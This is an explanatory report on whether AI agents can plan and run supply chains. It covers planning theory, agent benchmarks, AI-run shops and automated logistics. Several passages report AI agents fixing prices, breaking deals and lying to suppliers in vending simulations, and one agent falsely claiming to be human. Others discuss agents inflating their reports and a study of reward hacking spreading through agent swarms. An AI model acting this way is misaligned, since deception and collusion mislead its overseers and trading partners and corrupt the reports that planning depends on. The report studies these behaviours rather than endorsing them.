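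Better algorithms closed much of that gap sooner. Older methods rely on factorisation, a step that is hard to divide among many processors (*D-PDLP*, 2026). Newer methods start with a provisional plan and set of shadow prices. They expand activities that are worth more than they cost at those prices and cut the others. They then raise the prices of goods in short supply, lower those of goods in surplus, and repeat the process thousands of times. Graphics processors do this arithmetic very quickly. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reports using such a method to solve a problem with 13.6 billion variables on 76 graphics processors.

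| Source | Problem | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cottrell and Cockshott, exact solution | Balances for 10 million products | 1.5 million years (estimate) |
| Cottrell and Cockshott, direct inputs only | The same | 17 minutes (estimate) |
| Shalizi | Best plan with 12–13 billion variables | About 1,000 years (estimate) |
| Deza and colleagues | Best plan with 13.6 billion variables | 32 minutes (measured) |

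The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 15 million, but the problems are not equivalent. Deza and colleagues generated an artificial distribution network with 2 million constraints and only 34 commodities, each with 20,000 factories. Almost all of its variables are possible shipments from one factory to one warehouse. Shalizi's economy would need about 12 billion constraints, one to balance each good in each place, and its goods would be inputs to one another. The 32 minutes also exclude the time needed to prepare the data.

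Size alone does not determine difficulty either. In the same tests, a model of a retailer's supply chain with 201 million variables took under three minutes to solve on one processor, while a shipping problem of almost the same size took 97 minutes on two, even though it was simplified to ignore the need for whole numbers.

Even so, the amount of arithmetic is now a weak reason to think that planning a large industry is impossible. A planner does not need the perfect answer to every all-or-nothing choice, and Shalizi notes that fixed costs also undermine the theorems that markets find the best allocation. A self-copying industry would also probably make far fewer kinds of product than the Soviet Union did, because it would make few consumer goods.

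### The economic calculation debate

The economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920 by asking how socialist planners would find the cheapest way to build a railway. As Cottrell and Cockshott set out his argument, a farmer working alone can weigh more pasture against more hunting because he sees the results of both. Nobody can do this in an industry with thousands of intermediate goods, so planners need a common unit to compare a tonne of copper with an hour on a lathe. Mises believed that only market prices could provide one, and that machines and materials have market prices only where private owners trade them. He thought that planners without such prices would be "groping in the dark" and would fail, even if they had good intentions and an agreed list of final goods.

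The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, raising them when demand exceeded supply and lowering them when it fell short. By 1967 he thought a computer could do this in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, but he thought the market was a poor guide to long-term investment, because today's prices reflect today's conditions, which investment changes. This limitation matters for an industry meant to double in size every year or so.

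Shadow prices seem to answer Mises's objection, since they can be calculated without a market. The two-factory example does not quite prove this, because its dollar costs were market prices. A complete plan would have to replace those costs with physical quantities of ore, electricity and machine time.

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. *Information and Economics* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 1997) quotes it at length before criticising it. Hayek says that if planners had all the relevant facts, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But nobody has them all. Knowledge of such facts, like whether a certain machine is idle, is scattered and often contradictory, and the facts change every day. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users economise without needing to know why. Prices therefore give distant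 buyers the information they need, and what Hayek called "the man on the spot" can make the remaining decisions.

Cockshott and Cottrell reply that much of this knowledge is in ledgers, stock records and procedures rather than in people's heads. Firms make most economic decisions, and they rely on these sources, which computers can collect. Cockshott and Cottrell propose to measure costs in hours of labour and to let sales of consumer goods guide planned production. Kantorovich's shadow prices are probably a better measure because labour time leaves out the scarcity of natural resources, as Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) point out in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*.

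Hayek's present-day followers think all this misses the real difficulty. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued in 2023 that the difficulty is finding out which of the many technically possible production methods are economically worthwhile, and that people discover this only by trading. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that optimisation identifies the worthwhile methods once someone has listed the possible ones. They concede that their approach plans whole sectors but does not specify what happens at each site, and that it does not explain who would invent new methods or why.

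### Whether AI changes the answer

Part of the debate does not apply to an AI-run industry that mainly makes copies of itself. A national planner has to learn what millions of people want, and their tastes keep changing, whereas a self-copying system's parts list settles most of what it needs. Kantorovich similarly fixed the proportions of the goods and asked how many complete sets the economy could make. Shalizi objects that someone still has to choose the proportions, but a factory's parts list is much less arbitrary than a ratio of towels to nappies. Mises's original question of how to make the goods cheaply still applies, as does Hayek's point about local facts.

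Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns more local know-how into data that a headquarters can use, and it lets the headquarters process more data at once. In their model, a company has *N* similar sites, and central ownership is better than local ownership if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination raises the return on a manager's investment, *K* is the number of sites that headquarters can handle, and α is the share of the return that a manager could get alone. With ten sites and α at 0.3, coordination must multiply the return by 2.7 if headquarters can handle only five sites, but by 1.4 if it can handle all ten. The formula assumes that local knowledge can move to headquarters, which Hayek denied. The paper itself predicts that rare situations, for which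 little data exists, will remain difficult for some time.

Others think AI leaves Hayek's argument intact. The AI company Thinking Machines wrote in July 2026 that planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", not for lack of intelligence (quoted by DBx, 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek). Acemoglu (2023) calls AI socialism an interesting thought experiment but a superficial critique of Hayek. Even *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, accepts that a planner might not know what to compute.

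Simulations have not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The planner scored 0.10 and the better market 0.27 on a combined measure of shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms, where lower is better. But the paper also shows that the test favoured the planner, because the planner knew which inputs each sector needed while the market's firms ignored them, and about 40% of sectors in a typical run had no firm at all. The result is therefore very weak evidence about real economies.

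Sensors can supply many of the facts Hayek had in mind. A factory can automatically report an idle machine or its stock of copper. But somebody has to install the sensors and keep the records consistent. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) mentions a researcher on Soviet planning who complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% on modelling.

False reports are a harder problem because better calculation can't correct them. Suppose the manager of factory 1 wants an easy week and reports 80 hours of machine time instead of 100. The planner moves 20 windings to factory 2 and pays $400 more than necessary. The plan still balances, so the arithmetic doesn't reveal the lie. If the manager reports 120 hours instead, the plan gives factory 1 too much work and 20 windings don't get made. Random errors tend to average out, but Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy for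 deliberate ones. Cockshott and Cottrell agree that planning needs incentives for accurate reporting, in a passage that P2P Foundation quotes.

Replacing human managers with AI removes some motives for lying, such as bonuses and fear of dismissal, but may create others. For example, an AI agent whose training rewards high reported output could learn to inflate its reports.

### One planner or many

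An AI-run supply chain could combine central planning with market bargaining, as large firms already do. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, its computers were generating each store's orders for new stock. Central managers decided what the stores would sell and negotiated with outside manufacturers.

Central coordination is attractive because it needs fewer connections. Linking 1,000 sites to headquarters takes 1,000 links, while having every site send messages to every other takes 999,000. But a central planner can be slow to react, so a local controller has to handle emergencies such as stopping a jammed press. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that contracts between machines would not cover every event, which is another reason to let the agent at each site make some decisions.

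Many agents could also share the calculation. Shalizi describes splitting the economy into separate problems that computers solve in parallel, passing prices and quantities between them. Each computer then resembles a firm. Splitting the problem makes the calculation much faster, though the parts fit together less well than in a single optimal plan. Prices alone may not be enough to coordinate them. If headquarters charged factory 1 $20 for each scarce hour, a winding would cost $120 at both factories, and factory 1 could not tell from the price that it should make exactly 20. It would also need an order or another signal, such as a growing pile of unused windings.

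This flexibility weakens the claim that an AI could not run a supply chain because central planning fails. AI agents could trade with each other wherever local knowledge matters most, and Hayek's argument supports that arrangement. Experiments can separately test how well present-day agents plan or trade.

### What a planner needs besides intelligence

An AI that could solve every equation above would still need live data, because a plan based on last month's stocks may send copper to a factory that has closed. Chile tried to provide such data for its state industries in the early 1970s with Project Cybersyn. Fernández Salguero recounts that the system collected factory reports in near real time and used statistics to pick out the unusual ones.

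An AI planner would also need the authority to place orders. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a computer system that scheduled when each shop should mix dough and call in extra staff. The shops followed the schedule because the company had made carrying it out the manager's job; otherwise it would only have been advice.

Authority inside one company does not extend to its suppliers. An independent copper smelter will expect payment, so the AI needs money and the legal means to spend it, or the backing of someone who can command the smelter to deliver.

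Finally, the planner needs honest reports from each site, and ways to check them. It can compare the number of motors a factory reports making with the copper and electricity it used and the crates it shipped. To hide a false report, a site would have to falsify all of these records consistently.

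## How well AI agents plan and run supply chains

Many supply-chain decisions look sensible at first but prove expensive weeks later, so a test of planning has to last long enough for the costs to appear. The Beer Game, a simple test that business schools have used since the 1960s, reduces a supply chain to one product and four firms. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of all four firms and compared the agents' costs with those of student teams.

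### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

The players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships what it can and decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Goods typically take two weeks to arrive. Holding stock costs money, and so does failing to fill an order on time. The players all try to keep the chain's total cost low, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

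In the standard game, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. This increase usually causes the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand become large swings in orders further up the chain.

Suppose each player expects the latest order to continue and tries to hold two weeks' worth of stock. When customers go from buying 4 units a week to 8, the retailer orders 8 to replace what it sold and another 8 to raise its stock from 8 to 16. The wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 16, so it orders 16 + 2 × 12 = 40. By the same rule, the distributor orders 112 and the factory makes 328, so a rise of 4 units in customer demand becomes a rise of 324 at the factory. A week later the retailer needs only 8 units, and the wholesaler orders nothing because it has far too much on the way. Human players often make the swings worse by forgetting goods they have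 ordered but not yet received.

The human results came from more than 100 students in 12 classes at Georgia Tech. With no special preparation, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% lower. In the best set-up, which added shared information and a limit on spending, costs were 80% lower. Some older models had roughly double the students' costs.

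These percentages are approximate. Given the models' average costs, the first implies that the students' costs averaged about 5,900, and the second implies about 6,900. Students may be a stronger benchmark than they seem, since Long and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced managers got similar results. Comparing the models with the ordering software that large firms already use would be a more demanding test.

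More information did not always help. When a central agent told the others what customers were buying that week, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped an older model a lot, but the newer ones did worse than with the current figure alone. Data on stock levels and goods in transit, which human players find useful, often made the swings larger. A headquarters that collects all this data may still have to choose what to pass on to each site.

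### When identical games turn out differently

Average costs conceal a reliability problem. Long and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times with the same customers, instructions and rules, but the agents' orders differed from game to game, because language models choose their output partly at random. The retailer's orders differed only a little between games, the wholesaler's more, and the distributor's and factory's most of all. The differences also grew from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip, and they measure it for each week with a ratio:

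Ψ = (variance of one player's order across games) / (variance of the order from the player below it)

A ratio above 1 means that the differences between games increase up the chain. If Ψ were 3 at each of the three steps from retailer to factory, the variance would grow 27-fold and the typical spread of orders about fivefold.

The ordinary bullwhip effect starts with a change in demand, but the agent bullwhip can occur without one. In another test, customers bought exactly 4 units every week, and the orders still diverged. An order that is slightly too large leaves extra stock, which changes the next order, and the supplier reacts to that change. Better demand forecasts cannot remove this source of instability.

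A common way to reduce randomness is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but the games varied about as much as before. They conclude that the models lack a sound rule for ordering. The models overreact to unfilled orders and fail to account for goods in transit, so a hundred answers mostly repeat the same faulty reasoning. This is probably only part of the explanation, since a perfectly consistent mistake would make all the games alike. Some randomness must remain in the chosen answers, and the overreaction then magnifies it along the supply chain.

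Two other remedies, reinforcement learning and a simple spending limit, worked much better. In reinforcement learning, a model plays many simulated games, and training strengthens the decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. The spending limit stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order.

| Model and set-up | Average cost | Costliest of 30 games | Variation between games |
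|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after reinforcement learning | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Variation here is the standard deviation as a share of the average cost. The benefit of the spending limit is less certain than the table suggests, because an earlier part of the same paper gives the saving for Qwen-3 4B as 3% instead of 22%.

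The training worked only when one model learned from the experience of all four positions. A copy of that model then played each role with only local information. When each player trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Long and colleagues attribute this to missing information about the whole system. But even with the shared model, the best results came from scoring each decision by that player's own later costs, so pooling experience may have mattered more than the scoring. Either way, independent firms that each trained an agent on private data would probably not get the same benefit.

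The spending limit also depends on a figure that a real business doesn't know in advance, because it allowed each agent to spend up to twice the total customer demand. A limit that is too loose prevents little, and one that is too tight keeps the agent from responding to a real rise in demand. An industry trying to double in size every year would have to keep raising its limits, and might struggle to tell growth from panic buying.

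### Tracing orders and winning stock

Each player in the Beer Game chooses one number a week. Running a real supply chain also involves a lot of investigation, such as finding out why a shipment has not arrived. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tests this with a simulated database of online orders. A customer's order may split into several deliveries, each with its own warehouse tasks, and the model has to use software tools to trace the links between them and report what went wrong. The hardest questions take more than 25 steps. The paper tests 19 models on these questions, with and without a procedure written by human experts.

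| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 34% |

The procedure raised GPT-5's score on the hardest questions from 14% to 89%. Many of the other models stopped before finishing the steps, even when given the instructions. Some lost details when an order had several parts. Claude Sonnet 4 often replaced an unusual status with a standard one. This is a serious fault because the unusual status may be the only sign that a delivery is in trouble.

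Voting helped here, although it had failed in the Beer Game. Guan and colleagues had each model make five separate attempts, reasoning between steps, and took the most common final answer. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 76% without a written procedure. Voting probably worked better here because of the task. All five attempts use the same fixed records, so a careless slip in one need not affect the others. In the Beer Game, each order changes the stocks and backlogs on which the next decision is based.

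Agents that belong to different firms also have to compete for materials. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 models act as rival retailers. Each starts with 22,500 units of money, bids for limited stock in auctions, then sets its prices and writes a slogan that affects how many buyers notice it. Over ten runs of six rounds each, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26,104, but 14 of the 20 models made less than 3,500.

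Most of the weaker models failed at buying. Profit correlated strongly with the share of demand that a retailer could fill from stock (a rank correlation of 0.88) but hardly at all with how well its slogan suited the buyers (0.16). A retailer that lost the first auctions had little to sell, and so less money for the next ones. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, never submitted a valid bid, so it had no stock in any game. OpenAI's o3 filled the largest share of its demand but made little more than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's profit, probably because it paid too much for its stock. A motor factory that could not buy copper at a sensible price would have the same problem, however well it planned its production.

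All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the companies that developed those models have since released much stronger ones. The results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes to expect than of what the best systems can do now.

### A year with a vending machine

Newer models have taken a longer test, Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the original 2025 version, every model failed in some runs. According to The Decoder, a typical failure began when the agent misread its situation, for example by treating an order as delivered when it had not arrived. The agent then repeated itself endlessly or abandoned the task. A larger working memory did not prevent these failures.

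Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor to Vending-Bench that lasts a full simulated year. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries fail or arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in early 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make around $63,000. Although this figure comes from a calculation rather than a person playing the game, it suggests that the models avoided disaster but didn't run the business especially well.

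Andon Labs has also run simulations in which models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same busy street and could email one another. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This is not directly comparable with the $63,000, because the three machines shared customers.

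The agents soon tried to fix prices. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Andon Labs' count, reported by TechFeed. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while Kimi K3 kept its side and lost sales. It also falsely told suppliers that it had better offers from their competitors. Five days before these results came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Standard safety tests may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent bargains.

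Other models show a similar pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, had largely stopped using such tactics but scored below the earlier Opus 4.7, partly because other agents could exploit it, according to a post about its system card that Backlist reproduces. Two models are not enough to show that honesty and profit conflict. Still, supply chain agents will have to be trained to resist exploitation without learning to deceive others, since a planner depends on accurate reports from every site.

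### Shops with real customers

Simulated suppliers and customers behave only in ways their designers thought of. To see what else might happen, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic chose a vending business because it is about as simple as a business can be, so an AI that failed at it would be unlikely to manage anything larger.

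The first AI shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, sold tungsten cubes below cost, and once claimed to be human. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

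One of Anthropic's most useful changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure for each new request, checking costs and delivery times before it named a price. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. In *SupChain-Bench*, too, a capable model did much better when it had a checklist to follow.

Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager helped less. Anthropic made it chief executive to set sales targets and stop Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why Cash had many of the same blind spots. An agent that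 designed merchandise was more successful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

People could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the company's chief executive. Anthropic suspects that much of this came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as friends to please.

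The *Wall Street Journal* ran the same experiment in its newsroom, where reporters tried to break the system. The agent started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The reporters also persuaded it to give away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to start a business, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In a small example of AI-directed human labour, Luna found painters, briefed them by telephone, interviewed applicants and hired two people to do the physical work. People at Andon Labs helped with the lease and permits and remain the staff's legal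 employers.

Luna's errors were mostly ordinary lapses of planning. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to call someone in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Later scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. Luna kept ordering more candles, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff and then put them on sale, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). The shop lost about $13,000 in its early weeks. Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. A visitor in September found the shop without customers and still losing money quickly.

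The rent alone is about $250 a day, so an experienced shopkeeper might have struggled too, and Andon Labs never expected much profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes better results at an AI-run café in Stockholm, but it covers only the first two weeks, when curiosity may have brought in many of the customers. None of these businesses was compared with an identical one run by a competent human manager, so it is hard to say how much the agent contributed to each result.

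### What companies already leave to software

Companies delegated some planning to software long before language models existed. Walmart's automatic store orders were an early example, and large firms now routinely use software to forecast demand and reorder stock. These programs follow fixed statistical rules, so the same data always produces the same order. The Beer Game agents lacked this consistency. Long and colleagues note that most firms using language models in supply chains give them one narrow task, such as forecasting or replenishment.

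Much of the new use involves paperwork. Gosmar, Pallotta and Zenezini (2025), in *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights*, describe a system that extracts data from nearly 80 types of document, including invoices, purchase orders and shipping notices, under human supervision. Two of the three work for the company that built it, which is a reason for some caution about their favourable assessment. They also cite research by others in which a group of planning agents at a real retail business cut weekly data-processing time by about 40% and made plans 22% more accurate. The success they cite in supplier negotiation comes from simulated contract talks, which are weaker evidence because a simulated supplier has no real money at stake and may be easier to persuade.

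Developers have been most careful with payment. In September 2026 Anthropic released ready-made code for a "merchant agent" that handles a shop's stock, prices and marketing, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* points out that Anthropic left payment to the retailers and their partners. Claudius could not pay suppliers either, and had to ask a person before each purchase. This safeguard takes little work in a shop with a few orders a day. In a supply chain that placed thousands of orders an hour, a person would have to approve them in bulk or set limits in advance, which brings back the difficulty of choosing the right limit.

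### Why long digital projects go better

Limits on how long or complex a task AI agents can handle cannot fully explain their failures in shops and supply chains, such as forgetting to staff a shop. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. The project was far longer and more intricate than running a vending machine, and it required many agents to build on one another's results.

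Agents that run supply chains get slower and less clear feedback than agents that write proofs. A proof checker tests each step soon after an agent writes it and rejects any that does not follow. Stock orders have no comparable check. In the Beer Game, an order's effects arrive weeks later, mixed with the effects of everyone else's orders, and the effects of building a new smelter might take years to appear. This makes it hard for an agent to learn which decision was the mistake.

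Errors also do more damage in a supply chain than in a mathematical proof. After a failed proof step, the agent has lost some computing time and can try again from the same point. A factory that has cut its copper into the wrong shape can't undo the mistake, and its customers may also have to stop work while it waits for more copper. Variation between runs matters so much partly because a supply chain can't make a hundred attempts and keep the one that works, as a mathematician can.

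Finally, suppliers, customers and competitors have reasons to mislead a purchasing agent, and many of Claudius's worst decisions began with someone's false claim. By contrast, nobody gains by deceiving a proof checker's users about whether a step is valid, and the checker would catch most attempts.

Simulation can supply some of what is missing. Agents can make mistakes without causing real losses and get months of feedback in minutes, which is how Qwen-3 4B learned to order steadily. But the method works only for problems that someone has put into the simulator, and the trained agents did not face dishonest suppliers or broken machines.

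AI agents working in groups can also pick up cheating from one another, even in purely digital work. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating carried over to new tasks, and rejecting the original cheat did little to stop the spread.

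Agents running a chain of factories would have many opportunities to cheat in this way, for example by reporting unfinished motors as finished. If one site's agent inflated its figures and other agents could see it, false reports might spread well beyond that site, and the planner would lose the independent records it needs to detect them. Vaid's results suggest that catching the first false report and refusing to credit it would not be enough. It might be safer to keep agents from seeing one another's shortcuts, but agents that share a supply chain need to see much of one another's work.

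## Automated logistics and factories in operation

Filling an order for copper requires digging the ore, transporting it and unloading it. At some sites, driverless machines already cover many of the long, repetitive stretches of that journey. People still do much of the work between stretches, such as unlocking a container from the one beneath it, and handle most problems.

### Driverless trucks in mines

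In an open-pit mine, driverless trucks carry rock from the diggers to a crusher or a waste heap. Evans explains in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that haulage is easier to automate than blasting or repair because the trucks repeat the same routes on a site the mine controls. Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, finished converting all 78 of its trucks to driverless operation in late 2025, although they came from two manufacturers. Rio Tinto's controllers supervise its trucks, trains and drills from a centre near Perth, more than 1,500 kilometres away.

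GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks. Mining Technology gives GlobalData's totals for the two previous years.

| July | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The world total nearly tripled in two years and has already passed the roughly 5,000 that Mining Technology expected for the end of 2030. But almost all the growth was in China. Elsewhere the number rose by 15% in the first year and 6% in the second. The 2026 count includes trucks that have the equipment but do not yet drive themselves, so the number at work is lower. Komatsu (2026) announced its 1,000th driverless truck in April, 18 years after it first sold the system. China added 1,753 trucks in the latest year alone, but Komatsu's are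 among the largest trucks made, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

Most mining equipment still needs an operator on board. Mining Technology reported an estimate that only 4.2% of the world's mine trucks, surface drills and underground loaders could run autonomously or by remote control. Li Binghao of the University of New South Wales, whom Evans interviewed, expects underground mines to remain only partly autonomous for the foreseeable future because they are complex.

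Former truck drivers now supervise the autonomous trucks. In a doctoral thesis on a Swedish mine's autonomous transport system, Erik Lund found that operators spend less time handling machines and more time monitoring the whole system, interpreting its signals, and stepping in when something fails (summarised in Luleå University of Technology's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation*, 2026). This is harder to do well when failures are rare. Sharon Parker, a work researcher quoted by Evans, warns that supervisors can become complacent and miss a problem, much as airline pilots lost flying skills by relying on autopilot until the industry required regular practice.

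### Container ports

At a container terminal, a crane on the quay lifts each box off the ship, a vehicle takes it to the storage yard, and another crane stacks it. Terminals have usually automated these steps in reverse order. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* calls a terminal semi-automated if only the stacking is automatic, and fully automated if the vehicles are too. A "completely automated" terminal also has quay cranes that run automatically or by remote control, so a person may still be operating the crane from an office.

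In the same inventory, 76 of about 850 large container terminals (9%) have some automation, and 50 of those 76 are only semi-automated. Xinhua's *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput* (2026) reports that China had 30 automated container terminals and 30 automated terminals for other cargo in 2025.

A conventional crane team includes eight tractor drivers, four people directing traffic under the crane, two crane operators and a signalman. Driverless vehicles replace the tractor drivers, the largest group. *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals* (Port Economics, Management and Policy) estimates that automation cuts the labour needed per quay crane by around 50–60%. The Fujian provincial government (2026) reports a 70% cut in frontline staff at one terminal.

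A union official says in Kenyon (2025), *A Dutch port demonstrates how automation in the industry could work*, that one of Rotterdam's terminals, which the press calls fully automated, still employs 600 people. They include remote crane drivers, mechanics, supervisors, troubleshooters, and the gangs who secure containers to the ship.

Ports have automated much larger tasks, but workers still secure containers by hand. *On the lash* (Davison, 2026) quotes the TT Club, a transport insurer, which says this is true even in the most modern terminals. Workers fit metal twistlocks into the corners of each container to hold it to its neighbour, and remove them at the other end. They work beneath hanging loads and among moving vehicles, sometimes with fatal results. Ports have had strong reasons to automate the job for years, so it probably remains manual because automation is difficult or expensive,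 rather than because ports have neglected it.

Quay cranes are hard to automate partly because the ship moves while the crane is working on it. MarineLink's *ABB Introduces Quay Crane Automation Solution* (2026) describes a new system that lifts and places containers itself, so that one operator can supervise several cranes. But automation has had mixed results. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, mentions a port where the automated equipment worked more slowly than conventional equipment.

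### Lorries on public roads

Driverless lorries are much rarer than driverless mine trucks. The American company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. According to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), Aurora's vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026 and now serve ten routes across the southern United States. One route is about 1,000 miles long, too far for a single driver to cover without a legally required rest. Aurora says driving straight through can cut the journey time nearly in half.

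ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026) reports that a few weeks after the launch, the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to put an observer behind the wheel of its driverless trucks while they still contained prototype parts. Bad weather also restricted driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, although software released in February 2026 can cope with rain, fog and strong wind.

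Aurora then ordered a new generation of trucks that need no observer. In late October 2026 it had built just over 20 of them and expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. To reach 200 with new trucks alone, it would have needed about 20 a week for the remaining nine weeks, a pace it planned to reach only in early December. The 30 trucks it already had in February may help, but the target looks hard to meet. Its forecast of 30,000 trucks by 2030 is far more speculative.

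Besides driving, a lorry driver inspects and refuels the vehicle, secures the load, and deals with problems at the customer's gate. If the lorry is driverless, someone else has to do this work. In China, where driverless vehicles run short routes in ports and logistics parks, some sites have given part of the driver's role to a control room. iChongqing's *From Test Grounds to Worksites, China Scales Up Real-world Deployment* (2026) describes one where a single safety operator dispatches several vehicles at once.

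### Warehouses and pavements

Warehouses are well suited to robots because the floor is flat and the owner controls who walks on it. Commonly, low robots slide under sets of shelves and carry them to a person, who picks out the item. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed a million robots. People still unpack mixed deliveries, handle awkward items, and retrieve goods that have fallen where a robot can't reach them. Moving a pallet of identical motors is much easier to automate than assembling a shopper's order for a lamp, a book and a bag of soil.

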